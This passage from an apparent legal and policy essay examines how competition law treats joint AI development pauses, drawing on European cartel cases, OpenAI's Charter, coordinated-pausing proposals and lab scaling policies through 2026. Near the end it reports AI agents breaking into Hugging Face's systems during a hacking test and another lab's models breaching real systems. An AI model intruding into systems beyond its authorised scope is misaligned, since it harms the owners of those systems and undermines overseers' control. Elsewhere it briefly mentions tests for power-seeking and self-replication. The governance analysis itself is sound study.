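| Technical or economic progress | New machines would use at least 15 to 20 per cent less electricity | The pause leads to better safeguards, and not only to later models |
| A fair share for consumers | Savings on electricity would cover the higher price in 9 to 40 months | Users gain enough safety to make up for the wait |
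| Indispensable restrictions | An industry-wide target, information campaigns or eco-labels would not have achieved as much | Joint testing or separate pauses would not be enough |
| Remaining competition | Makers still competed on price, brand and performance | Labs still compete on the price and quality of existing models |

The Commission also counted benefits to people who had not bought a machine. It put a price on each tonne of pollution avoided and estimated that society would gain more than seven times the extra amount buyers paid. It wrote that these gains would have satisfied the second condition even if buyers had saved nothing. This is the most useful part of the decision for labs, because most of the people a pause might protect are not their customers. An American court that followed *Professional Engineers* would not weigh safety against competition in this way.

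The makers also checked on one another without revealing trade secrets. Each sent its production and sales figures to an independent notary, who gave the other makers only the combined totals for the previous year. Labs could use a similar intermediary, although it would have to report much more often than once a year to expose cheating quickly enough.

But the washing-machine makers were withdrawing their least efficient machines while better ones were already in the shops. A frontier pause would withhold the most capable models, and customers would have no equivalent to buy instead. The Commission could also use electricity bills and estimates of pollution costs to calculate the benefits of the washing-machine agreement. Nobody has comparable figures for how much a pause would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

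### The Chicken of Tomorrow

A Dutch case shows how an agreement with a popular aim can fail for lack of measurable benefits. In 2013 poultry producers and supermarkets began planning the "Chicken of Tomorrow", under which all fresh chicken sold in supermarkets by 2020 would come from birds raised in better conditions. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) rejected the plan in January 2015, after studying what shoppers would pay for the improvements. According to ACM's *Industry-wide arrangements for the so-called Chicken of Tomorrow restrict competition*, shoppers would pay more for animal welfare and the environment in general, but not for these measures. The benefits to shoppers therefore did not outweigh the higher costs and the loss of choice.

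This test would be difficult to apply to AI. A chatbot subscriber may not know how much a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe is worth, and a survey of subscribers would leave out everyone else at risk.

After the decision, the companies launched their own welfare schemes, and ACM's *Welfare of today’s chicken and that of the ‘Chicken of Tomorrow’* found that virtually all the chicken in Dutch supermarkets now came from birds kept in better conditions than the joint plan had required. This supports the view that competition can improve a product more than an agreement would. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a shopper can choose chicken with a welfare label, but a customer who chooses a safer model is still exposed to the risks from other companies' models.

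### Carmakers who agreed not to clean more

In 2021 the European Commission fined carmakers for holding back a technology that cuts pollution. Many diesel cars reduce their emissions of harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. A larger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills and so remove more of these gases. For more than five years, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged information about their cars' expected average use of AdBlue. The Commission concluded that this conduct could limit how far carmakers cleaned exhaust beyond what the law required.

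The fines came to €875 million. Volkswagen had to pay €502 million and BMW about €373 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, according to EFE's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. All three admitted taking part. Bristows' *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act* notes that the Commission classed the conduct as a restriction by object. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 per cent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021). Labs could not count on the same discount now that there is a precedent.

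The Commission objected to only some of the carmakers' cooperation. They could agree on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, discuss the fluid's quality and develop software to control the dose. None of these projects stopped a carmaker from cleaning its exhaust more thoroughly than its rivals did.

The European cases suggest a distinction between a minimum standard and a limit on improvement. The washing-machine makers set a minimum for efficiency and remained free to exceed it, whereas the diesel carmakers removed the incentive to do better than the legal minimum. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, made a similar point in 2019, saying that companies may cooperate to improve their products but not collude to avoid improving them.

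A joint pause is hard to classify because it resembles both the diesel case and the washing-machine case. Customers value a more capable model, as they value a cleaner car, and a pause limits how capable models may become. But if greater capability also makes a model more dangerous to other people, the pause looks more like the withdrawal of a harmful product. An agreement to release no model that fails a safety test fits the washing-machine case fairly well, provided that each lab remains free to use stronger safeguards. An agreement to stop all frontier training fits it less well, because it could also stop a lab from developing a safer model. The French technology site Clubic compared the diesel case with the AI slowdown in 2026. It reported a warning from Roger Alford, a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, that a collective agreement not to deploy safety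 measures could expose the labs to a charge of manipulating quality.

The distinction would help labs argue their case, but it would not exempt them. The Commission still classed the washing-machine agreement as a restriction of competition, and the makers needed the exception to keep it.

### What European and British guidance allows

The washing-machine makers were able to notify the Commission of their agreement and wait for a formal decision. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the exception, and they risk a fine if they are wrong. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on how to judge sustainability agreements. Its open list of aims includes protecting the environment, human rights and animal welfare. Labs could argue that preventing a catastrophe belongs on the list, since the chapter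 defines sustainable development partly by the needs of future generations.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, companies may set a joint sustainability standard, including one that phases out harmful products, with little legal risk if they meet certain conditions. The standard must be voluntary and open to all competitors, and participants must be free to apply a stricter one. They may share only the sensitive information that the standard requires. They must also either have a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent or avoid a significant rise in price or fall in quality. The leading AI labs together would almost certainly exceed 20 per cent, and a long delay to better models might count as a loss of quality.

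A pause that did not meet these conditions could still qualify for the exception in Article 101. Under the guidelines, companies can count benefits to society if the customers harmed by the agreement largely belong to the group that benefits, and their share of the benefit makes up for the harm. Preventing a catastrophe fits this requirement well, because a catastrophe would also harm the people who pay for chatbots. An agreement that eliminates competition for a limited time may still qualify if competition can develop normally afterwards, so a pause with a fixed end date would be easier to justify than an indefinite one.

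Evidence would be the main difficulty, because companies must show that the benefits are concrete and verifiable. Suppose a pause costs European users €5 billion, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cost them €10 trillion. Lowering the chance of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth €10 billion to them, so the pause passes the test, but a reduction of only 0.01 points is worth €1 billion, and the pause fails. Experts could easily disagree about the reduction by more than a factor of ten. The labs would also have to explain why the EU's AI legislation does not already deal with the danger, because an agreement is rarely indispensable if the law already requires the same result.

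British law has an almost identical ban and exception in the Competition Act 1998. In October 2023, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued its Green Agreements Guidance, under which companies that agree to fight climate change may count the benefits to all British consumers, including those who do not buy the product. For other environmental agreements, companies may normally count only the benefits to their own customers. The CMA also invites companies to discuss a planned agreement informally, and it does not expect to fine those that follow its advice in good faith.

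The CMA treats climate change specially because the problem is so large and affects everyone, and the same reasons apply to an AI catastrophe. But its guidance covers only environmental agreements, so labs would have to persuade the CMA to extend the approach to AI.

### Why American approval would not be enough

Labs could not avoid these rules by making their agreement in California. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) explains that EU competition law can reach any foreign company with activities or customers in the EU. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so a lab with annual revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $4 billion. Customers can then sue for damages.

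Permission from the US government would not change this. In an earlier stage of the wood pulp case, in 1988, the American producers, whose export association was exempt from American antitrust law, argued that Europe should not punish what the United States allowed. The Court of Justice replied that the exemption allowed them to form an export cartel but did not require it, so they could obey both laws by not forming one. A lab with an American exemption or a favourable letter from the Justice Department would be in much the same position. Labs would have a better argument if an American law ordered them to pause, because they would have no choice. But the EU courts have developed that defence mainly in cases about laws within the EU.

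Limiting the pause to the United States would rarely work, because a lab usually trains a model once and sells access to it worldwide. A halt to training in America therefore also delays the product for customers in Paris and London.

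## 2018 to 2023: the first proposals for AI labs to pause together

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its Charter in April 2018, more than five years before any lab had a scaling policy. The Charter sets out the company's principles for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning largely autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first.

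### A promise to help the leader

The Charter's example of a trigger for the promise is that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would settle the details case by case. The Charter does not say who would estimate the odds or judge the rival's values, which presumably leaves both to OpenAI. A company that wanted to keep racing could decide that the leader was not careful enough.

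The promise is one-sided because the leader does not have to slow down or share its work in return, and other rivals can keep racing. Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop because a rival was about to succeed, whereas under a conditional pause it would stop because its rivals had stopped. The Charter is also nearly the reverse of a competitor exception, which lets a lab carry on when a careless rival pulls ahead. A lab could adopt both, helping a careful leader and racing a careless one, but it would have to decide which kind of rival it faced.

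In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The company's new principles, published in April 2026 as *Our principles*, do not repeat it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although the Charter still contained the clause that June. *Our principles* also contains something closer to a joint pause. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

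### How competition law applies to the promise

Hua and Belfield examined the Charter's clause in 2021 as one of fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies. The others included sharing information, monitoring one another and setting common standards. Their analysis covers EU law, but they expected that cooperation that raised concerns in Europe would probably raise them in the United States too.

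A company that adopts such a clause on its own makes no agreement, so Article 101 does not apply. A second lab can read OpenAI's Charter and independently decide to copy it, because European law lets companies adapt to what their rivals do. But a regulator may see the first clause as an invitation and the second as an acceptance. An understanding between the two labs may break the law as soon as they reach it, even if no project ever comes close to AGI.

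Carrying out the promise creates a separate risk. Article 101 would not apply if OpenAI independently slowed its work or moved its researchers to safety projects, without discussing the timing or method with the leader. OpenAI could also join the leader's research. EU rules exempt some joint research, but in 2021 they required the partners' combined market share to be no more than 25 per cent if the research improved on a technology already in that market. Hua and Belfield thought that a company leading the race might already be too large to qualify.

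Joint research is hardest to defend when both companies could have built the product alone, are close to launching it and have few serious rivals. Hua and Belfield therefore advise companies to cooperate as early as possible. The Charter's example trigger comes late, because it applies only when a rival will probably succeed within two years.

If the exemption for joint research is not available, the companies need the general exception in Article 101(3). They would have to show that racing makes AI less safe and that monitoring or outside audits would not be enough, and also leave some effective competition in place. Hua and Belfield describe this last requirement as a catch-22, because each additional company that joins slows the race further but weakens the legal defence. They suggest slowing the race substantially while leaving some viable competitors outside.

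Their main safeguard is for each company to make its promise alone, without contacting rivals to persuade them to follow. If companies agree on a common aim, each should be free to pursue it in its own way. A lab that steps back to help the leader should move its staff to safety research instead of closing its AI work altogether. Joint projects should combine different skills, since the resulting cost savings are easier to prove than gains in safety. These precautions matter partly because a company that has fallen behind can complain to the European Commission and, if it took part in the earlier talks, supply evidence about them.

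Hua and Belfield also considered the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to give away part of their profits above a very high level, such as $1 trillion. A company could sign such a clause with a charitable trust, without involving its rivals. But it might want to know that its rivals would sign too, and a side agreement between them to do so could break competition law. Hua and Belfield thought this risk was low, because giving away profits only indirectly discourages a company from selling more. A conditional pause also depends on rivals doing the same, but it limits output directly, so its legal risk should be higher.

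### The open letter of March 2023

The best-known call for a pause came from outside the companies. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not pause quickly.

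No leading lab paused in response. In *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett wrote that the letter had probably contributed to a backlash against warnings of catastrophe. Sceptics saw a gap between what existing models could do and the danger the letter described. If people came to regard such warnings as false alarms, they might ignore a justified one later.

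Because the labs did not pause, the legal question also went untested. If they had all stopped for the same six months, a plaintiff could have compared the open letter to the cinema chain's letter in *Interstate Circuit*. The labs would have had a reasonable reply, because the institute was not an important customer and had asked for a pause on safety grounds.

### A pause that starts with a failed test

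The open letter asked for a pause at a fixed time, whatever the models then in training could do. Alaga and Schuett wanted labs to pause each time a test revealed a sufficiently dangerous capability, and only then. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought a lab should stop developing a model in that case. Their proposal extends the pause to the other labs.

Suppose Lab A is training a model called Heron, and Labs B and C are training similar models. The scheme has five steps. First, testers find that Heron can break into the control systems of power stations. Second, Lab A stops training Heron and similar models and does not release them. It also restricts access to any similar models already on the market and stops publishing research that would help others build one. A lab cannot withdraw a model once anyone can download its weights, so Alaga and Schuett say participants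 should not release the weights of frontier models.

In the third step, Labs B and C learn that Heron has failed and pause their similar work. Lab A then isolates Heron, protects it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. It might also restrict who can use the finished model and for what. The fifth step is to resume work once the models meet a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test Heron failed.

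Alaga and Schuett leave open the most difficult questions, which are how dangerous a model must be to fail a test and how closely Lab B's model must resemble Heron before Lab B has to stop. A danger threshold that is too low could repeatedly halt the industry over minor problems, while one that is too high could let a dangerous model pass. In 2023 the only ready-to-use tests they knew of were for power-seeking, meaning a model's attempts to gain control its developers did not intend. They knew of none for the kind of hacking Heron can do.

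The trigger also differs from that of a conditional pause. Lab B stops because Heron is dangerous and its own model may be dangerous in the same way, and this safety reason would remain even if Lab A kept training. The scheme therefore resembles a threshold pause that any lab's model can trigger. But if the labs promise one another to respond this way, they have still made an agreement.

### Who decides and who has to stop

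There are four versions of the scheme, and Heron's failure has different consequences in each.

| Version | Who tests Heron | Why Labs B and C pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Lab A, an outside tester or both | Public pressure | Each lab for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | Their contract with Lab A | The labs together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor that all three labs use | Their own contracts with the auditor | The auditor |
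| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | Action by a regulator | The regulator |

Under voluntary pausing, no lab is obliged to stop. The public expects labs to publish test results before releasing a model, which gives outside researchers time to raise concerns. If Lab A publishes Heron's test results and pauses, and the resulting pressure leads Lab B to pause too, Lab C can still keep training without breaking any promise, and Lab A can resume whenever it chooses.

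Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to introduce, because labs already test their models and nobody has to negotiate a contract or pass a law. It can also adapt quickly if a danger turns out to be smaller or greater than expected. But money, prestige or national interests may matter more to a lab than public pressure. Labs may also hide embarrassing results or, deliberately or not, design tests that their own models will pass. A single lab that refuses to join could cause severe harm. Alaga and Schuett therefore see voluntary pausing as a temporary measure and prefer all the other versions.

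They also suggest that a lab could publish a commitment to pause if anyone's frontier model turns out to be dangerous. That commitment would fit easily into a scaling policy. To avoid an antitrust problem, each lab should make it without discussing it with the others. Hua and Belfield gave much the same advice about the Charter.

In a pausing agreement, the labs sign a contract with one another. Lab A must tell the others that Heron has failed, and Labs B and C must pause similar work even if their own models have passed every test. The labs monitor one another, an independent arbitrator settles disputes, and a lab that breaks the contract pays a penalty.

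The contract gives the labs a stronger reason to comply than public pressure does, and they could probably sign one sooner than a legislature could pass a law. But Alaga and Schuett doubt that they would sign. A lab that did sign could still pay the penalty and continue, because courts in many countries rarely force a company to perform a contract. If the penalty were $1 billion and Lab C expected to gain $3 billion by continuing, it would expect to come out $2 billion ahead. Penalties that rise with revenue would make this less attractive. Even if all the labs complied, companies would be enforcing the pause themselves, with little public oversight of a matter of public safety.

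Alaga and Schuett report the view that such a contract would violate American and European antitrust law, but they are not antitrust experts and do not try to settle the question. They recommend that labs ask a specialist law firm for an opinion. Alternatively, each lab could make its commitment to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The Forum would require its members to pause when any member's model failed.

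They imagine that separate agreements with the Forum would avoid the antitrust problem, but the earlier cases give reasons to doubt this. The American engineers' ban on competitive bidding was also a rule for members of an association, and Article 101 expressly covers decisions by trade associations.

Each lab signs a contract with the same outside auditor, which tests all their frontier models. When Heron fails, the auditor tells Lab A to pause and notifies Labs B and C, whose contracts require them to pause too. None of them may resume without the auditor's permission.

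Alaga and Schuett find this version particularly promising, because it would work better than public pressure and seems more achievable than legislation. All the models would face the same tests, an outsider would have less reason to favour a lab than its own staff would, and the auditor's access would help it detect cheating. But a lab might lose billions of dollars because of one auditor's judgement, so it would probably join only if it trusted the auditor and its main competitors joined too. The tests could be dangerous if a careless auditor encouraged a model to show its most harmful behaviour. Stopping Heron's training might also not be enough if the model was already too dangerous to contain.

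Different labs could use different auditors, and a failure found by any auditor would still trigger a pause for everyone. That would give labs more choice, but the auditors might disagree about what counts as failure. A lab that was behind might also try to trigger a pause to catch up.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that an auditor could reduce the antitrust risk, because Labs B and C would hear about Heron without speaking to Lab A. This would limit the exchange of sensitive information, but it would not necessarily remove the agreement. Each lab would still sign up knowing that the plan works only if the others take part, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on that kind of knowledge in the film distributors' case.

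Under **a legal requirement**, every frontier lab must hire an outside auditor and pause if a model fails. Lab A must report Heron's failure to a regulator, which alerts Labs B and C, supervises the investigation and decides when work may resume. The regulator can also fine labs that break the rules. Lab C must join the scheme, though it could stay out under the other three versions.

This version offers the best chance of compliance and gives a democratically accountable body a say. Alaga and Schuett think governments should eventually adopt it. But legislation takes time, and dangerous models might be developed first. Companies could lobby for weak rules, the regulator might be reluctant to enforce them, and legislators would struggle to write a definition of "frontier AI model" that stayed accurate as the technology changed.

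The antitrust risk is lowest when the law orders each lab to stop, because the labs then do not need to agree on anything. Alaga and Schuett write of a regulator "asking" the other developers to suspend their work, although they also want it to enforce the pause. If the regulator only asked and the labs agreed among themselves to comply, the regulator's encouragement would not be a defence under the 1940 ruling on the oil companies.

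### Obstacles that remain in every version

A lab might pass the test with one model and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined before release differed from the one OpenAI released. An auditor could check for this by calculating a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights and asking the company that supplies the computing power to confirm that the released model's fingerprint matches. The check would hold only until the next update, which might require a new test.

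A pause in training doesn't necessarily stop progress either. Some methods for making models safer also make them more useful, and researchers could keep improving their techniques on small models. When Labs A, B and C resumed large training runs, these improvements could combine to produce a sudden jump in capability. Alaga and Schuett therefore want the pause to slow capability research as well as release, with limits on the data and computing power available for safety work. A court that treated the pause as an output restriction would probably see these limits as broadening the restriction.

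The leading lab might also have a reason to report a danger falsely. If Lab A was ahead and could keep selling its existing models, it might exaggerate Heron's failure so that Labs B and C could not catch up. Open testing and protection for whistleblowers would make this riskier for the lab. Evidence that a lab had used a pause in this way would help a plaintiff portray the scheme as a cartel.

To reduce the legal risk, Alaga and Schuett advise a lab that discovers a danger to tell its rivals about it without mentioning any plan to pause or encouraging them to pause. They also say labs should share as little commercially sensitive information as possible, should not retaliate against companies that refuse to take part and, in the United States, should avoid explicit limits on prices or output that would let them profit. Lab A could follow all this advice under voluntary pausing, by publishing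 what Heron can do and letting the other labs decide for themselves what to do, but not under a pausing agreement, whose purpose is to make the others stop.

Alaga and Schuett wrote their paper as the first scaling policies were appearing, and they cited Anthropic's policy of September 2023. They wanted other labs to adopt similar plans and to state in advance the conditions for resuming work.

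## 2023 to 2026: how rivals' conduct entered the published safety policies

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Alaga and Schuett cited, took effect on 19 September 2023 and contained a threshold pause. Anthropic (2023) promised to stop scaling up its models, or to delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. That promise depended almost not at all on what its rivals did. By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies that depended partly on their rivals' conduct.

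### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but posed no real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them. Before Anthropic could release the model, experts had to try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it.

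To know when to pause, Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at about one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the warning should come at about 100. A model that passed at 90 units would next be tested at 360, well below 600.

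If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company could write a new test, update the policy and continue. Otherwise training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the capability threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during a pause.

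Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Elsewhere in the policy, it said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state's reckless scaling made a global catastrophe imminent and AI could help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible. An ordinary commercial rival with weaker safeguards would not have counted as such an emergency.

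The first policy therefore created little antitrust risk. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said that it was "unilaterally adopting" its protocols and that it would like all frontier developers to adopt similar policies. A plaintiff could quote the second remark, but Anthropic intended to follow its policy whatever its rivals did, so it was not offering them anything in return for adopting one.

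*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a later commentary on the LessWrong forum, called the company's presentation of its policy misleading in practice, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the commentator did not expect Anthropic to pause for as long as it lacked sufficient safeguards. The policy's text partly supports this criticism, since it allowed Anthropic to replace a test it judged too cautious and allowed the board to change the policy itself.

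### Exceptions for careless rivals

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), kept the commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue, from the best evidence available, that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also extended the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had come at the expense of quality.

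By May 2025, the pause had become more specific. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if Anthropic's safeguards were late, it could first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that needed better security. Training could resume once the security was good enough, even if the safeguards for release were not ready. Anthropic expected to need the stronger restrictions only rarely.

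This version also had a competitor exception, in a footnote to the clause on changing the policy. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the total risk. In that case it would acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This was close to the excuse the company had rejected in 2023.

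OpenAI had adopted a similar exception a month earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High threshold needs tighter security during development and, for weapons and cyberattacks, strong safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

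This is a threshold pause, since it depends on OpenAI's own model. But OpenAI decides what the Critical standard requires, and on a literal reading the halt ends when the company has specified the safeguards, though elsewhere in the framework OpenAI promises that they will reduce the risk enough during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

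According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. OpenAI must also first confirm rigorously that such a release has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

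The last condition stops OpenAI from copying the least careful company, but it still lets that company influence the standard. Suppose OpenAI normally blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival with an equally capable model blocks 50 per cent. OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival at 60 per cent, but whether it could go that low would depend on its own estimate of how much the change would add to the total risk.

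Google DeepMind went further in one respect. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the safeguards themselves might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and the February version recommended measures for each level to the whole industry. It listed a hold on development or release as one possible response when safeguards were insufficient, which is weaker than a promise to stop. A third version, published in September 2025, added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

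Google DeepMind's condition can encourage rivals to improve their safeguards, because they know that Google DeepMind is more likely to improve its own if they do. The condition can also give every lab a reason to wait for the others.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that general promise with narrower ones that depend on what competitors do. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the changes as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent.

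The main reason Anthropic gave was the collective action problem. Under earlier versions, it had aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued that society cares about the total risk from all models, which could rise if a careful developer paused alone and lost its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

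The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is small for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons, because Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard whatever its rivals do. The difference is largest for models that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that nobody, including a malicious employee or a user backed by a leading state, could cause a catastrophe much more easily by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the results for outside review. It expects to lead the industry in reducing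 risk but does not guarantee that models this advanced will be safe.

Coordination would also make the industry standard easier to meet. Under Anthropic's recommendations, a lab acting alone has to protect its model weights from theft by any rival, but labs in a credible industry-wide safety scheme would not have to guard against one another.

Anthropic also introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". Risk Reports, published every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are and whether the company thinks their benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When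 that argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 lists three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
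| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Reduce overall risk at least as much as those competitors do | Yes, until it has done so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither promise to delay applies in a close race with a careless competitor. The first requires Anthropic to have a significant lead, and the second requires it to show that all its competitors are safe, which a single careless lab makes impossible.

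A lab can lose its lead while it delays. Anthropic does not define a "significant" lead, but suppose it means at least three months and the nearest competitor is nine months behind. If that competitor keeps working at the same pace, Anthropic's commitment to delay ends after about six months, even if the safety work takes a year, whereas a threshold pause would have lasted the full year.

Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. It could easily observe a rival's product launches, but it might not know how close a secret model was to completion or how well the rival protected its weights. The second commitment therefore gives rivals a reason to publish evidence of their safety work.

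The commitments also depend on the meaning of "highly capable". In February, Anthropic applied the term to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, a model can qualify if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress also meets the threshold if it is probably due to automation and further acceleration seems likely. For example, if effective compute had been growing ninefold a year, a doubling would mean 81-fold growth in a year, which is two years' progress in one.

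Anthropic added in July that automation would not meet the second test if it merely offset a slowdown from other causes. Progress could therefore be much faster than it would have been without AI tools and still not trigger the commitments, unless the models could also replace the company's researchers.

### Objections to version 3.0 and Anthropic's answers

The most obvious objection is that Anthropic weakened its promise just as it expected competition to make the promise harder to keep. A safety commitment is most useful when a company is tempted to ignore it. Anthropic answers that a careful lab that stops alone leaves development to careless ones. This answer is stronger for a lab in the middle of the field than for the leader, whose new models may push everyone else to move faster. The policy partly reflects this difference, since it retains the promise to delay when Anthropic is well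 ahead.

Comparing a lab's risk with everyone else's can also mislead. Suppose each of five labs adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can point out that stopping alone would still leave a four-point risk, but if all five continue for this reason, the total remains five points. Anthropic tries to guard against this by requiring itself to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. This may help the public or a government respond, but it does not require Anthropic to stop.

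Another concern is how much Anthropic leaves to its own judgement. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers receive a nearly complete copy and can publish their criticism, but they cannot block a model. In April, Anthropic issued version 3.2, which let the Trust request further reviews and approve the reviewers.

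If the LessWrong commentator was right that the old policy did not strictly require a pause, Anthropic gave up less by rewriting it than it appeared to. Even so, employees and customers could point to the old wording if the company went ahead without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, they would first have to argue about the size of Anthropic's lead or the quality of its rivals' safeguards.

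Version 3.1, also issued in April, addressed the impression that Anthropic would now pause only in the listed situations. The company wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in other cases too, and described this as mainly a clarification. The wording allows a decision like the delay to training in November 2026 but does not require one.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

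OpenAI's threshold pause came under pressure in the summer of 2026. In July, the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached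 real-world systems during testing. OpenAI did not make its pause depend on what Anthropic or any other rival did.

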